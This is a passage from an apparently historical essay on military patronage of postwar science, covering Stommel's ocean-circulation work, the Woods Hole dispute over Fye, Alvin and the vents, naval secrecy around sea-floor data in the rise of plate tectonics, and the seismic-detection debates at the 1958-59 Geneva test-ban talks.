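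The thermocline puzzled Stommel because heat gradually mixes downwards, and over the centuries the warm layer should have blurred into the cold water below. He proposed that cold water was rising slowly beneath the thermocline almost everywhere, which held the heat back. In the simplest version the two effects balance, and the temperature at depth z is

T = T_d + (T_s − T_d) e^(−wz/κ)

where T_s and T_d are the temperatures at the surface and in the deep, w is the speed of the rising water, and κ measures how fast heat mixes downwards. If w is zero, the water is equally warm all the way down. An upward flow of a few metres a year is enough to give a warm layer of about the right thickness.

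Water that rises across a whole ocean has to sink somewhere, and observations suggested that it did so in two small regions, one in the North Atlantic and one in the Weddell Sea off Antarctica. Stommel sketched this picture in *Nature* in 1957 and insisted that it was not a theory. He then worked out the mathematics with the physicist Arnold Arons, and they published the main results in 1960.

The Earth's rotation gives the model its strangest feature. Water leaving through the top of the deep layer stretches the column of water beneath it. A stretched column has to spin faster, like a skater pulling in her arms, and it does so by moving towards the nearer pole, where the planet's turning about the vertical is stronger:

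βv = f ∂w/∂z

In this equation v is the northward speed of the water, f depends on latitude as in the formula for the wind, β is the rate at which f increases northwards, and ∂w/∂z is the change in upward speed with height. So in both hemispheres the deep water in the middle of an ocean should creep towards the pole, at about ten metres a day. In the North Atlantic this takes it towards the place where cold water is sinking. The cold water can only reach the rest of the ocean in a narrow, faster current, which the equations place on the western side no matter where the water sinks.

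Stommel, Arons and Alan Faller tried this in a rotating tank 2.1 metres across. They walled off a wedge to represent an ocean, covered it to exclude wind, and let dyed water in and out through slots. A western current formed in every arrangement. In 1957, John Swallow and Valentine Worthington reported finding a deep current flowing towards the equator under the Gulf Stream, as Stommel had predicted. Their report came three years before the main papers, so it tested his early reasoning more than the finished model.

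The rest of the model has held up less well. The University of Exeter's *Classic and Historical Papers* calls it "at best, only a partial description" of the deep circulation, because water probably does not rise evenly everywhere and winds and the current around Antarctica also affect the flow. The National Academies' *50 Years of Ocean Discovery* (2000) describes it as highly idealised.

In 1961 Stommel showed that even a very simple circulation can have two stable states. He imagined two connected basins, one warm and salty, the other cold and fresh. Cold and salt both make water denser, so the differences in temperature and salinity drive the bottom water in opposite directions, and the stronger effect determines which way it flows. A large enough disturbance could tip the system from one state to the other. Stommel noted that this invited speculation about climatic change, and climate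 scientists still worry about such a shift.

Oreskes thinks that Stommel would not have framed the problem as he did without the Navy's trouble with sonar, and his first job at Woods Hole supports her view. But plenty of other oceanographers had worked on the thermocline during the war, and Oreskes is surprised that so few followed it up. The Navy had drawn attention to the clue, but Stommel was unusual in using it.

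The Atomic Energy Commission also deserves some of the credit, alongside the Navy. Arons told Oreskes that he and Stommel began thinking about deep circulation at about the time of a 1954 meeting at Woods Hole, which the commission had organised to discuss dumping nuclear waste at sea. The commission needed to know how long deep water stays down. Stommel and Arons estimated between 200 and 1,800 years, which did little to support leaving radioactive waste there.

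### The Palace Revolt

Stommel came to dislike how the money was changing Woods Hole. In 1940 the institution had 18 scientists, 15 of them part-time, and a budget of $104,400. By 1957 it cost $2.5 million a year to run, and the federal government paid $2.4 million of that, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *WHOI Office of the Director records, (Paul McDonald Fye)*. The trustees decided it needed a manager, and in 1958 they appointed Paul Fye, a chemist who had spent most of the previous decade at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory, working chiefly on explosives. The budget doubled within about two years.

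Stommel, the oceanographer William von Arx and other staff objected that Fye was pushing the institution towards research that served a sponsor's mission, leaving too little room for individual curiosity. Jouvenet writes that they wanted to understand the ocean's full physical, chemical and biological complexity, and feared that researchers who kept to assigned tasks would miss unexpected discoveries. Fye dismissed this as nostalgic "pastoralism", and Stommel replied that if Fye did not want his scientists to be shepherds, he evidently wanted them to be sheep.

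The rebels held a vote of no confidence and demanded that the trustees ask Fye to resign. *Palace Revolution, 1961-1962*, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's catalogue of the surviving letters, lists their complaints to the trustees' executive committee and a memo in which the committee backed Fye, both dated 19 December 1961. Many of the rebels left. Stommel may have left before the revolt, which Oreskes dates to 1960. The National Academies' *Henry Stommel* and the MBLWHOI Library both date his departure for Harvard to 1959 and connect it with his dislike of Fye's policies. He returned in 1977, when Fye retired.

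Oreskes thinks this was largely a revolt against the Navy, while Woods Hole's own history treats it as a quarrel over how large and businesslike the place should become. In 1991, von Arx blamed the shift from block grants to grants for particular projects, which he said had turned the best scientists into "entrepreneurs" with payrolls to meet. A civilian agency that funded individual projects could have had the same effect. Fye also continued to favour applied research in the 1970s, when he was seeking civilian funds.

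Fye himself had conceded part of the rebels' case in 1959, when he told the National Science Foundation that dependence on military projects had always influenced the direction of research to some degree. He was asking the foundation for money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the point, but he is unlikely to have invented it. The rebels did not remove him, but in the next two years the institution set up a tenure system and created six departments, which moved decisions closer to the people doing the research.

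### Alvin and the hydrothermal vents

The submersible *Alvin*, which carries three people, arrived at Woods Hole in 1964. Oreskes writes in her *Introduction* that the Navy wanted it for salvage and for developing a long-range system to detect Soviet submarines. At the planning stage, few scientists at Woods Hole could imagine much use for it. In January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with another aircraft over Spain, and one of its hydrogen bombs fell into the Mediterranean. *Alvin* helped the Navy recover the bomb 80 days later from a depth of 870 metres. Scientists could not use *Alvin* for basic research until the first three years of naval missions were over, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

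In the 1970s, French and American researchers took *Alvin* down to the mid-ocean ridge west of the Azores. They found volcanic debris, landslides and terrain as rough as any on land. Many people had pictured a quiet, lifeless plain there.

In February 1977 an expedition of geologists and chemists, with no biologist among them, went to the Galápagos Rift in the Pacific to look for the hot springs that theories of the sea floor had led them to expect. About 2,500 metres down they found warm water flowing out of the rock, surrounded by dense clusters of clams, mussels and tube worms. No sunlight reaches that depth. Bacteria there get their energy from hydrogen sulphide in the water, a process called chemosynthesis, and the animals live on the bacteria.

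Scholars disagree over how much of this to credit to the Navy. Watkins and Ohnesorge count the vents among the discoveries that came out of research on naval problems. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* instead connects them with the entry of other funding agencies, and the National Science Foundation paid for the 1977 expedition. But *Achievements in Physical Oceanography* mentions that some of the foundation's ocean grants in 1952 were as small as $6,100 a year. It seems unlikely that the foundation would have commissioned a deep submersible a decade later for scientists who had not asked for one.

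The early naval missions did not delay the discovery of the Galápagos vents by much, because *Alvin*'s original steel hull could go only to about 1,800 metres, well short of the vents. The Navy paid for the titanium hull that doubled its depth range in 1973. So the Navy built and improved a submersible that scientific funders alone would probably not have bought, and researchers used it to find the vents once a funder with other interests was choosing the dives.

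Munk would put more weight on the Navy's generosity. He recalls that naval officers with scientific interests and academics who cared about the Navy made decisions together, and that strong-willed scientists usually got their way. Much of the American evidence for ocean eddies also came from Navy-sponsored work. These slow whirls, around 100 kilometres across, carry more than 90% of the ocean's kinetic energy, but oceanographers had missed them for a century because a few ships on widely spaced lines could not detect them. In the Soviet Union, the head of the main oceanographic institute opposed the new work because he wanted to keep surveying along the old lines.

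Munk remembered the arrangement as someone who had prospered under it and held a Scripps chair named for the Secretary of the Navy. Stommel also prospered under it, but he still objected. We can learn little from either man's experience about researchers, many of them biologists, whose questions did not interest the Navy.

### What happened to marine biology

In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin* to study giant squid, which people knew only from animals caught in fishing nets or found dead or dying on beaches. The Navy refused, according to Jouvenet. Science News reports that Japanese scientists took the first underwater photographs of a live one in 2004.

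Oreskes sees the refusal as a sign of a missed opportunity. It shows the Navy's priorities, but it doesn't show that science lost forty years of squid research because of the Navy. A bright, noisy submersible might well have frightened the animals off. The Japanese team used bait and a camera on a long line, which was far cheaper than *Alvin*. A fisheries agency or a foundation could have paid for something similar with a film camera in the 1960s, but other patrons were also uninterested in giant squid.

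Sonar also contributed to marine biology. Operators in deep water kept recording a band of echoes a few hundred metres down, well above the bottom. The band rose at sunset and sank at dawn. Martin Johnson of Scripps, who had spent a decade studying the daily migrations of plankton, was in the room when Munk heard a report of these "false bottoms". Johnson said at once that they were copepods, tiny crustaceans. He was right that the layer was made of living animals, though small fish turned out to cause many of the echoes.

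The Navy's money could support good biology if the animals made or reflected sound. Woods Hole hired Backus, a fish specialist who had never taken a formal physics course, into its underwater-sound group, where the layer became one of his main problems. He spent much of his first two years hauling hydrophone cables and wondering whether this was why he had gone to graduate school. But his chief encouraged him to follow his own interests, and he gradually became a scientist in the group instead of a deckhand. Schevill used the engineers' listening equipment to study the sounds of marine mammals.

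Biologists also had other patrons. After the sardine catch collapsed, California and its fishing industry paid for large surveys of the sea from the late 1940s. The Atomic Energy Commission funded studies of how radioactivity moved through marine life. In the 1960s Howard Sanders and Robert Hessler at Woods Hole, with grants from the National Science Foundation, dragged a fine-meshed sled along the deep sea floor and found far more species in the mud than anyone had expected.

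None of these patrons could match the Navy's support for deep-ocean research. The whole country spent about $23 million on ocean research in 1958, and only about $9 million of that went to basic research, according to *Two Years of Turbulence Leading to a Quarter Century of Cooperation* (Byrne and Dinsmore, 2000). Deep-sea biologists needed large ships, whereas coastal biologists could work from a small boat or a seaside laboratory. The Office of Naval Research paid for most of the ship time at places such as Woods Hole.

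Oreskes's evidence may make the neglect of biology look more general than it was. Jouvenet, who admires her book, is somewhat uneasy that it draws such broad conclusions from so few research centres. Oreskes chose three that had received a great deal of Navy money, and she would have found more biology at fisheries laboratories and coastal stations. Still, those three centres trained many of the country's oceanographers, who learned to think of the sea mainly as something that sound and submarines pass through.

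How underwater noise affects marine life is a stronger example of a neglected question than the squid. The Navy was putting a great deal of sound into the sea and had the instruments and experts to study the consequences, but the findings might have led to restrictions on its operations. Fisheries agencies had little reason to study the question, since whales and deep-water animals were not their main business. Watkins and Ohnesorge find the gap especially striking for this reason. Oceanographers knew little about the subject when the public began to worry about sonar and whales.

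## Secret sea-floor data and the acceptance of plate tectonics, 1950 to 1968

The Navy also wanted to know the shape of the sea floor. A submerged crew cannot take sights of the stars, but it can find its position by recording the depth of water beneath the boat and matching the rises and dips to a detailed chart. In 1934 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Oceanography and Navy* described a growing demand for accurate depth contours among navigators of surface ships newly fitted with echo sounders. Gravity surveys helped with missile guidance, and magnetic surveys helped with compasses. *Airborne Geomagnetic Surveys by the United States Hydrographic Office* (Stockard, 1955) explained that the magnetic figures on many ocean charts were old readings corrected for changes in the Earth's field. The field changes too irregularly for such corrections to stay reliable.

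The Navy closely guarded detailed depth surveys. A Navy guide that seems to date from 1971, reissued by the U.S. Coast Guard (1988), classed a survey as secret if a crew could use it to fix a position to within a quarter of a nautical mile, and classed charts made for precise navigation by depth as top secret. The reissued guide gives two reasons: an enemy could navigate by the data, and the data could expose the units taking part in secret operations. Officials could downgrade some secret charts to confidential if the makers spaced the contours more widely and removed notes about the survey lines, but the public still couldn't see confidential charts. The rules of the 1950s may have differed in detail.

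Magnetic readings were mostly open. The U.S. Naval Oceanographic Office published those that ships took while on other missions, along with the depths measured on the same lines. So the Navy was willing to release a single line of soundings, and mainly kept secret the closely spaced surveys and the contour maps drawn from them. Geologists could also cite decades of published gravity measurements, but the Navy kept its later satellite gravity data secret until shortly before NOAA used them for a new sea-floor map in 1995.

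### Drawing the Atlantic without contours

Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp, geologists at Lamont, were compiling soundings of the North Atlantic in the early 1950s. In 1952 Tharp noticed a valley along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, the underwater mountain range down the middle of the ocean. She called it a rift, and earthquakes later turned out to occur along it, according to *Marie Tharp's Seafloor*.

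Heezen and Tharp could not publish an ordinary contour map because new depth maps were "born classified", as *Extending modern cartography to the ocean depths* (Doel, Levin and Marker, 2006) puts it. They drew a physiographic map instead, which shows the landforms in perspective, as they would look from the air if the ocean were drained. It first appeared in 1957 with the Bell Telephone System's technical journal, according to Crouch Rare Books. Bell's engineers were laying the first telephone cables across the Atlantic, and *Extending modern cartography* finds that the map depended heavily on their support as well as on Navy-funded voyages.

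Heezen, Tharp and Ewing explained the method in *The Floors of the Oceans* (1959). They read the depth at every peak, trough and change of slope on the echo-sounder records, and plotted each ship's track as a profile with the heights exaggerated 40 times. They then sketched the features along the tracks on a chart and filled the gaps by extending the trends from one track to the next. They called the relief between tracks "speculative".

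The printed map had a scale of about 1:5,000,000, so a quarter of a nautical mile was less than a tenth of a millimetre on paper, too small for a submarine crew to navigate by. But a valley 30 kilometres wide was six millimetres across and easy to see. The map therefore showed the large pattern of plains, ridges and rift, which mattered most for a theory of the whole ocean, but not the depth at any given point. The drawing also exaggerated heights 20 times, so a 3-degree slope looked like a 46-degree one.

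The map did not distinguish mountains that a ship had crossed from those the authors had inferred. But the accompanying book included a chart of the ships' tracks and 26 profiles across the rift valley, so a geologist without clearance could check the main discovery. The secret data also lacked some of what was missing from the map. Where two tracks crossed the ridge far apart, nobody knew whether the valley ran straight between them or jumped sideways, and a contour map made from the same soundings would have been just as much of a guess there.

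### Hess and the young sea floor

Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton, was close to the Navy for most of his career. In 1934 he joined a gravity survey aboard an American submarine in the Caribbean, according to Linda Hall Library's *Harry Hess* (2021). During World War II he commanded a transport ship in the Pacific and used its echo sounder to discover flat-topped underwater mountains, which he named guyots. He published the discovery, but much other wartime geophysics stayed secret, according to *An Evidentiary and Epistemic Shift*. He later became a rear admiral in the Naval Reserve.

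Harry Hess's theory of sea-floor spreading circulated as a manuscript in 1959, according to LibreTexts' *Harry Hammond Hess*, and he submitted a version to the Office of Naval Research in 1960. *History of Ocean Basins* (Hess, 1962), which he called "an essay in geopoetry", gave the full argument, which began with a shortage of sediment on the sea floor. Sediment settles in the deep sea at roughly a centimetre every thousand years. Over four billion years, that should have built a layer 40 kilometres thick, or 17 after compaction, but seismic surveys had found only about 1.3 kilometres. At the same rate, the present floor had been collecting sediment for about 260 million years.

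The number of volcanoes suggested a similar age. The oceans held an estimated 10,000 volcanic seamounts. If they had formed steadily over four billion years, a new one would have appeared only every 400,000 years, a rate that seemed far too slow to Hess. At one every 10,000 years, the floor would be about 100 million years old. Nobody had recovered rock older than the late Cretaceous from the deep sea or from oceanic islands. Hess concluded that the ocean floor was young even though the water was ancient.

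He proposed that hot rock rises under the mid-ocean ridges and forms new sea floor, which moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the Earth, mainly around the Pacific. This accounted for the unusual heat flowing out of the ridges, the rift along their crests and the shallow earthquakes beneath it. He estimated the speed from older geological evidence that South America and Africa had separated about 200 million years ago. At one centimetre a year on each side, the gap would have grown to 4,000 kilometres.

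Hess's theory also removed an old objection to continental drift, which was that nobody could identify the forces that earlier versions needed to push continents through the ocean floor. Hess proposed that the continents rode passively on the moving rock beneath them, though he admitted that most geologists still considered movement in the Earth's solid mantle a radical idea.

Oreskes argues that these ideas could have come together much sooner. Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades* reports a talk in which she said that scientists had laid the groundwork by the late 1930s. The Navy then classified the depth data, and researchers complained of "the Navy's Iron Curtain". She described Hess's work in the 1960s as nearly identical to his work in 1938 and said that he returned to it because of British publications. Hess strongly criticised the secrecy.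 Watkins and Ohnesorge also quote Oreskes's warning that when only a few people have the data, important questions may be "not merely unanswered but also unaddressed".

Most historians of plate tectonics have stressed the Navy's contribution to the theory. Doel finds that almost all of them agree that defence money paid for the instruments and surveys that supplied the evidence.

### Stripes on the sea floor

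Magnetic evidence changed most minds. In 1955 and 1956 the Coast and Geodetic Survey ship *Pioneer* was mapping the sea floor off the American west coast, and researchers from Scripps arranged for it to tow a magnetometer. A Navy ship made one of the twelve cruises that collected magnetic data, according to USGS's *Marine magnetic data from twelve cruises of Pioneer and Rehoboth* (2023).

*Magnetic Survey off the West Coast of North America* (Mason and Raff, 1961) describes how a ship towed a magnetometer 500 feet behind it, away from the magnetism of the hull. The ship followed parallel lines about five miles apart, and radio beacons on shore gave its position to about a tenth of a mile. After subtracting the smooth regional field, the researchers found long north-south stripes in which the field was alternately stronger and weaker than expected. The difference was about 400 gammas in a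 field of roughly 50,000, or less than 1%. Some stripes ran for more than 500 miles, and at the great east-west faults the pattern broke off and resumed elsewhere. Vacquier et al. (1961) matched the pattern across one fault and found that the two sides had slid more than 1,000 kilometres past each other.

Mason had published the first part of the map in 1958. The Office of Naval Research supported the work, and anyone who read the journals could see the map. But Mason and Raff could not explain it. They considered lava flows, raised blocks of crust and intrusions from the mantle. They could make each fit the readings almost exactly, but none showed up clearly in the topography or the seismic measurements.

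Fred Vine, a graduate student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on the sea floor in 1963. As lava cools, its magnetic minerals keep the direction of the Earth's field at the time. The field has reversed many times, and during the reversed periods a compass needle would have pointed south. If new floor forms at a ridge and moves away on both sides, each period of normal or reversed field should leave a pair of stripes, one on each side of the ridge. Normal stripes usually strengthen the field a ship measures today, and reversed ones weaken it.

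*Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges* (Vine and Matthews, 1963) used a survey that the British naval ship HMS *Owen* had made over a ridge in the Indian Ocean the previous November. Vine and Matthews modelled two isolated underwater volcanoes on a computer, and one seemed to be magnetised backwards. The readings across the ridge looked nothing like those uniformly magnetised rock would produce, but a model with blocks about 20 kilometres wide, magnetised in alternating directions, matched them much better. They also applied the idea to Mason and Raff's Pacific stripes. The Office of Naval Research partly funded this British work too.

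To turn a stripe into a speed, one divides its width by the time it took to form:

v = w / T

Here v is how fast the floor moves away from the ridge on one side, w is the width of the stripe and T is the time between the two reversals that bound it. A 20-kilometre stripe that formed in 500,000 years gives 4 centimetres a year. The stripe at the centre of a ridge has grown in both directions since the last reversal, so the calculation uses half its width. In 1966 geologists put that reversal at 700,000 years ago, so a central stripe 40 kilometres wide gives 20 kilometres divided by 700,000 years, or about 2.9 centimetres a year. The two sides of the ocean separate at twice that speed.

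In *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, Vine (1966) obtained the same speed, 2.9 centimetres a year, for the Juan de Fuca Ridge off Vancouver Island. A year earlier, he and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson had calculated only 1.5 centimetres a year, and the speed had seemed to vary erratically. Their list of reversals, based on dated lavas on land, omitted a short period of normal field and wrongly put the latest reversal at a million years ago. With the corrected dates, the speed became nearly constant. Cores of deep-sea mud independently confirmed the dates.

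Vine also had a new survey of the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, where the stripes were parallel to the ridge and matched on both sides. They implied that the sea floor was spreading at a little less than 1 centimetre a year on each side. Volcanic rocks in Scotland and Greenland suggested that the ocean there began to open about 60 million years ago, and its floor now extends 600 kilometres on each side of the ridge, which gives roughly the same rate. Geoscientist's *Frederick John Vine* (2025) credits the interpretation of the stripes with the general acceptance of spreading and drift. By 1968 geophysicists, with help from new earthquake records, had developed these ideas into plate tectonics, in which the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move relative to one another.

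### Did secrecy delay the theory?

A delay of decades is hard to reconcile with Hess's own paper. Its heat-flow evidence and seismic profiles date from 1956 and 1959, and its account of the central rift dates from 1960. Studies of ancient magnetism in continental rocks, published in 1959, persuaded him that the continents had moved. He had thought the guyots were more than half a billion years old until a colleague reported much younger fossils from them in 1956. Hess wrote that little of a respected 1947 summary was still useful, because of the "relatively small but crucial amount of factual information" collected since. He may have had the outline of an idea in 1938, but he did not yet have this evidence for it.

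Access to secret data also doesn't distinguish the people who found the answer from those who missed it. Heezen knew the Atlantic soundings as well as anyone, but he hoped his map would support a different theory, in which the Earth had expanded and the oceans had opened as cracks. Hess rejected this theory because nobody could explain what had made the planet expand or where the extra sea water had come from. Vine and Matthews, at a British university, worked from published American maps and a British survey. This comparison involves only a handful of people, though, and it can't show what might have happened if Heezen had been free to discuss detailed contours with every interested geologist.

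Other obstacles had nothing to do with the Navy. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, independently thought of the same explanation for the stripes, but two journals rejected it in 1963 as too speculative, according to the Government of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading*. Vine named the lack of a plausible mechanism as one of the main obstacles to accepting continental drift over 40 years. Many geologists in the southern hemisphere had been more willing to accept drift, even without the secret American soundings. Even after 1963, the stripes were poor evidence until researchers working on land had dated the magnetic reversals, which classified depth charts could not have helped them do.

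There is a better case that secrecy caused a shorter delay. One early objection to Vine and Matthews was that the Pacific magnetic stripes did not seem to run parallel to any ridge. Detailed contours of that part of the Pacific might have helped geologists recognise the small ridges there sooner. The Navy did not publish its atlas of western North Pacific depth charts, described in *Pacific Sea Floor Mapping* (2015), until 1969, when the argument was almost over.

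The Reykjanes survey may have involved another short delay. The Naval Oceanographic Office flew it in 1963, the year Vine and Matthews published, and it answered the objection that nobody had found stripes parallel to the crest of a ridge. Vine wrote in 1966 that this objection had lasted because, until recently, no large, detailed survey of a crest "was thought to be available". He didn't say whether the cause was secrecy, slow processing or ignorance of the survey. The delay was at most three years, and the survey might not have been done without the Navy.

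## Underground tests and the Geneva talks, 1957 to 1960

Seismology began receiving generous military funding later than oceanography did. While countries tested their bombs in the air, they could rely mostly on filters and microphones to detect each other's tests. On 19 September 1957, the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb beneath the Nevada Test Site, and all the radioactive debris stayed underground. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, call this test, code-named RAINIER, the first of its kind. Fallout had become a problem for weapons designers as well as a public worry. In 1956 the head of testing for Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, had waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep the local fallout acceptable.

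Burying the bomb also removed most of the evidence of a test, leaving only the seismic waves. In 1958 the physicists Brown and Bethe pointed out in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that a contained explosion sends out no radio signal and releases no radioactivity into the air. Any sound that escapes is too muffled to recognise even a few hundred miles away.

The usefulness of those waves was easy to misjudge. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that stations had detected RAINIER no more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a single record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales note that the Alaskan record shows many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. Around ten earthquakes a day worldwide send out waves as large as RAINIER's. An analyst therefore has to work out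 which signals at different stations came from the same event before trying to locate the event and then identify it.

### The first-motion test

In 1958 experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. Because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, its first P-wave should move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, the rock on the two sides of a fault slips in opposite directions, so the P-wave begins as a push in some directions and a pull in others, and the ground first moves down at some stations.

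A clear downward first motion at one station is therefore enough to show that an event was an earthquake. Upward motion at every station does not prove that it was an explosion, because an earthquake's downward motions may have missed all the stations, so a network with few stations will be unable to distinguish many earthquakes from explosions.

The ground is never quite still, so the test fails for small events. A P-wave often begins with a slight movement and then grows. If the first swing is lost in the noise, the analyst sees only the second, which goes the other way, and an explosion looks like an earthquake. The 1958 experts assumed the first swing had to be twice as large as the noise, but a year later American seismologists thought it had to be three times as large. Dishonest station staff could produce the same error by switching a few wires, which turns an upward movement on the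 record into a downward one.

### The Conference of Experts

Early in 1958 a committee under Hans Bethe advised the White House that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions of one or two kilotons. The committee had data from only one such explosion, and none of its members was a seismologist. Jacobson and Stein (1966) report in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that when Bethe presented the findings to the National Security Council, about five minutes of the 45-minute discussion concerned detection, and the rest concerned how a test ban would affect the military balance.

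President Eisenhower wanted scientists from both sides to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a ban. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, at the Conference of Experts. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air, and wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests. The Western delegates objected that those stations were inadequate and that the country under suspicion ran many of them.

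Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, based their estimate on the first-motion test instead. They wanted five stations to record a clear first motion from 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, which required about 650 stations worldwide. Fedorov said the Soviet Union would not accept so many.

William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise at five kilotons, and the conference adopted a design based on it. The design called for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The land posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake-prone regions and up to 1,700 in quieter continental ones. Each would have around ten seismometers. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an inside account that the CIA later released, gives the staff of each post as perhaps 30 specialists.

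The experts claimed that this network would identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That still left between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents that looked like five-kiloton explosions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* put this at two to eight alarms a month, and inspectors might have to investigate each one on site. The experts did not settle whether inspections would be automatic or a government could veto them.

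Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could cheat, but Scoville left thinking otherwise. The Soviet scientists had pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, while the West suggested settling for five. They had also given way on foreign observers aboard sampling flights and, in principle, on inspections. Their conduct at one conference could not prove what their government would do later, but it was evidence against the suspicion.

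### HARDTACK II and Romney's estimate

In October 1958, just before a pause in testing, the United States fired several more bombs underground in the HARDTACK II series. Only two, LOGAN at 5 kilotons and BLANCA at 19, produced enough seismic data to check the experts' work.

The results showed that seismologists had overestimated RAINIER's magnitude. They had averaged the readings of seven nearby stations, all of which recorded unusually large waves, and had ignored three others within the same distance that recorded nothing. Because only stations with strong signals counted, the average was too high. The revised magnitude was 4.06 instead of 4.25. On a logarithmic scale, that means waves about 65% as large (10^−0.19), which is close to the 60% that officials heard on 30 December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But each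 magnitude had a margin of error of 0.4, about twice the correction.

The first seismic motions were also fainter than expected. The same officials learned that the experts' claims about five-kiloton explosions applied instead to explosions closer to twenty kilotons.

On 28 January 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis, told a Senate subcommittee how many earthquakes the Geneva network would now fail to distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. He put the number at 700 to 3,000 a year worldwide, of which 100 to 500 would be in the Soviet Union and China. (Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600.)

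RAINIER's new magnitude explains little of this increase. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a correction of 0.19 multiplies their number by only about 1.6. Problems with the first-motion test probably account for most of the rest. The experts had expected this test to fail for one earthquake in ten. If it failed for nearly all earthquakes, the number of suspicious events would rise almost tenfold.

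By the early 1970s, the number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China had turned out to be about zero. Richards and Zavales trace Romney's estimate to three answers, all of which later changed.

| Question | Romney's answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year, worldwide | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense global network can reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
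| Yield of a magnitude 4.75 explosion in Nevada | about 19 kilotons | about 10 kilotons |

All three errors made a ban look harder to police than it was. Romney worked for the service that watched for Soviet tests, and an analyst in that position has reason to fear a missed explosion more than a false alarm. But the comparison with zero is a little unfair to him, because he was estimating what a network could do with first motion. The later success depended largely on comparing surface waves with P-waves, a method seismologists developed in the 1960s.

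The scientists who advised Eisenhower in 1958 may have made the opposite mistake. Jacobson and Stein think the advisers' hopes for a more orderly world may have affected how confidently they described the prospects for control.

The main weakness was ignorance about how often small earthquakes occurred. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in 1960 that counts of them existed only for California and New Zealand. Extending those counts to the Soviet Union introduced far more uncertainty than HARDTACK II had, and he thought Americans had probably made too much of the new data. The scientists who first explained the results to the negotiators had also regarded the change as within experimental error. Nobody had previously had much reason to pay for a count of Soviet earthquakes, but by 1963 researchers had found a third to a half as many that could be confused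 with explosions as they had expected, according to FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection*.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists connected magnitude m with yield Y, in kilotons, by a formula of the type

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

which gives

Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. In 1959 there were very few of these, all in Nevada. Richards and Zavales compare three versions of the formula for an explosion of magnitude 4.75.

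- Romney apparently used m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y. This gives Y = 10^(0.85 × 1.5) = 10^1.275, or about 19 kilotons.
- By 1981, with many more tests to work from, a seismologist had found m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for wet volcanic rock in Nevada. This gives Y = 10^(0.83 / 0.81), or about 10 kilotons.
- In 1992 researchers published m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for part of the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan. This gives Y = 10^(0.30 / 0.75) = 10^0.4, or about 2.5 kilotons.

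The same reading could therefore mean a bomb larger than the one that destroyed Hiroshima or one about an eighth of that size. Part of the difference comes from the rock at the two sites.

This mattered in February 1960, when the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American officials believed this meant a limit of about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests for a time. On the later figures, the threshold would have allowed tests of up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the Soviet site. Neither side could have calculated this, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb underground.

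One hint did come that same month, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and their government reported that the waves were as strong as those from five kilotons under RAINIER's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation and Richard's brother, refused to believe it without details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5. The difference in wave strength between sites became important again in the 1970s and 1980s, when American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a later limit on yields.

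Even the Nevada formula was in dispute. In November and December 1959 seismologists and physicists from both sides met again in Geneva to examine the HARDTACK II data. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows that they drew different lines through it. The Americans had

M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

and the Soviet scientists had

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

At one kiloton, the American and Soviet lines relating yield to seismic magnitude differ by about half a magnitude. The Americans therefore expected 25,000 earthquakes a year larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists eventually settled on 3,000. The American line puts magnitude 4.75 at about 13 kilotons, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 kilotons that officials had in mind in February.

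Much of the disagreement was about which stations to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations with very low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions. Seismologists call roughly that range the shadow zone, because slower rock in the upper mantle spreads the waves out and weakens them there. Without the excluded readings, BLANCA's magnitude rose from 4.8 to 5.1. The Americans insisted on using all the data. The statistician John Tukey said that his profession would look at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way".

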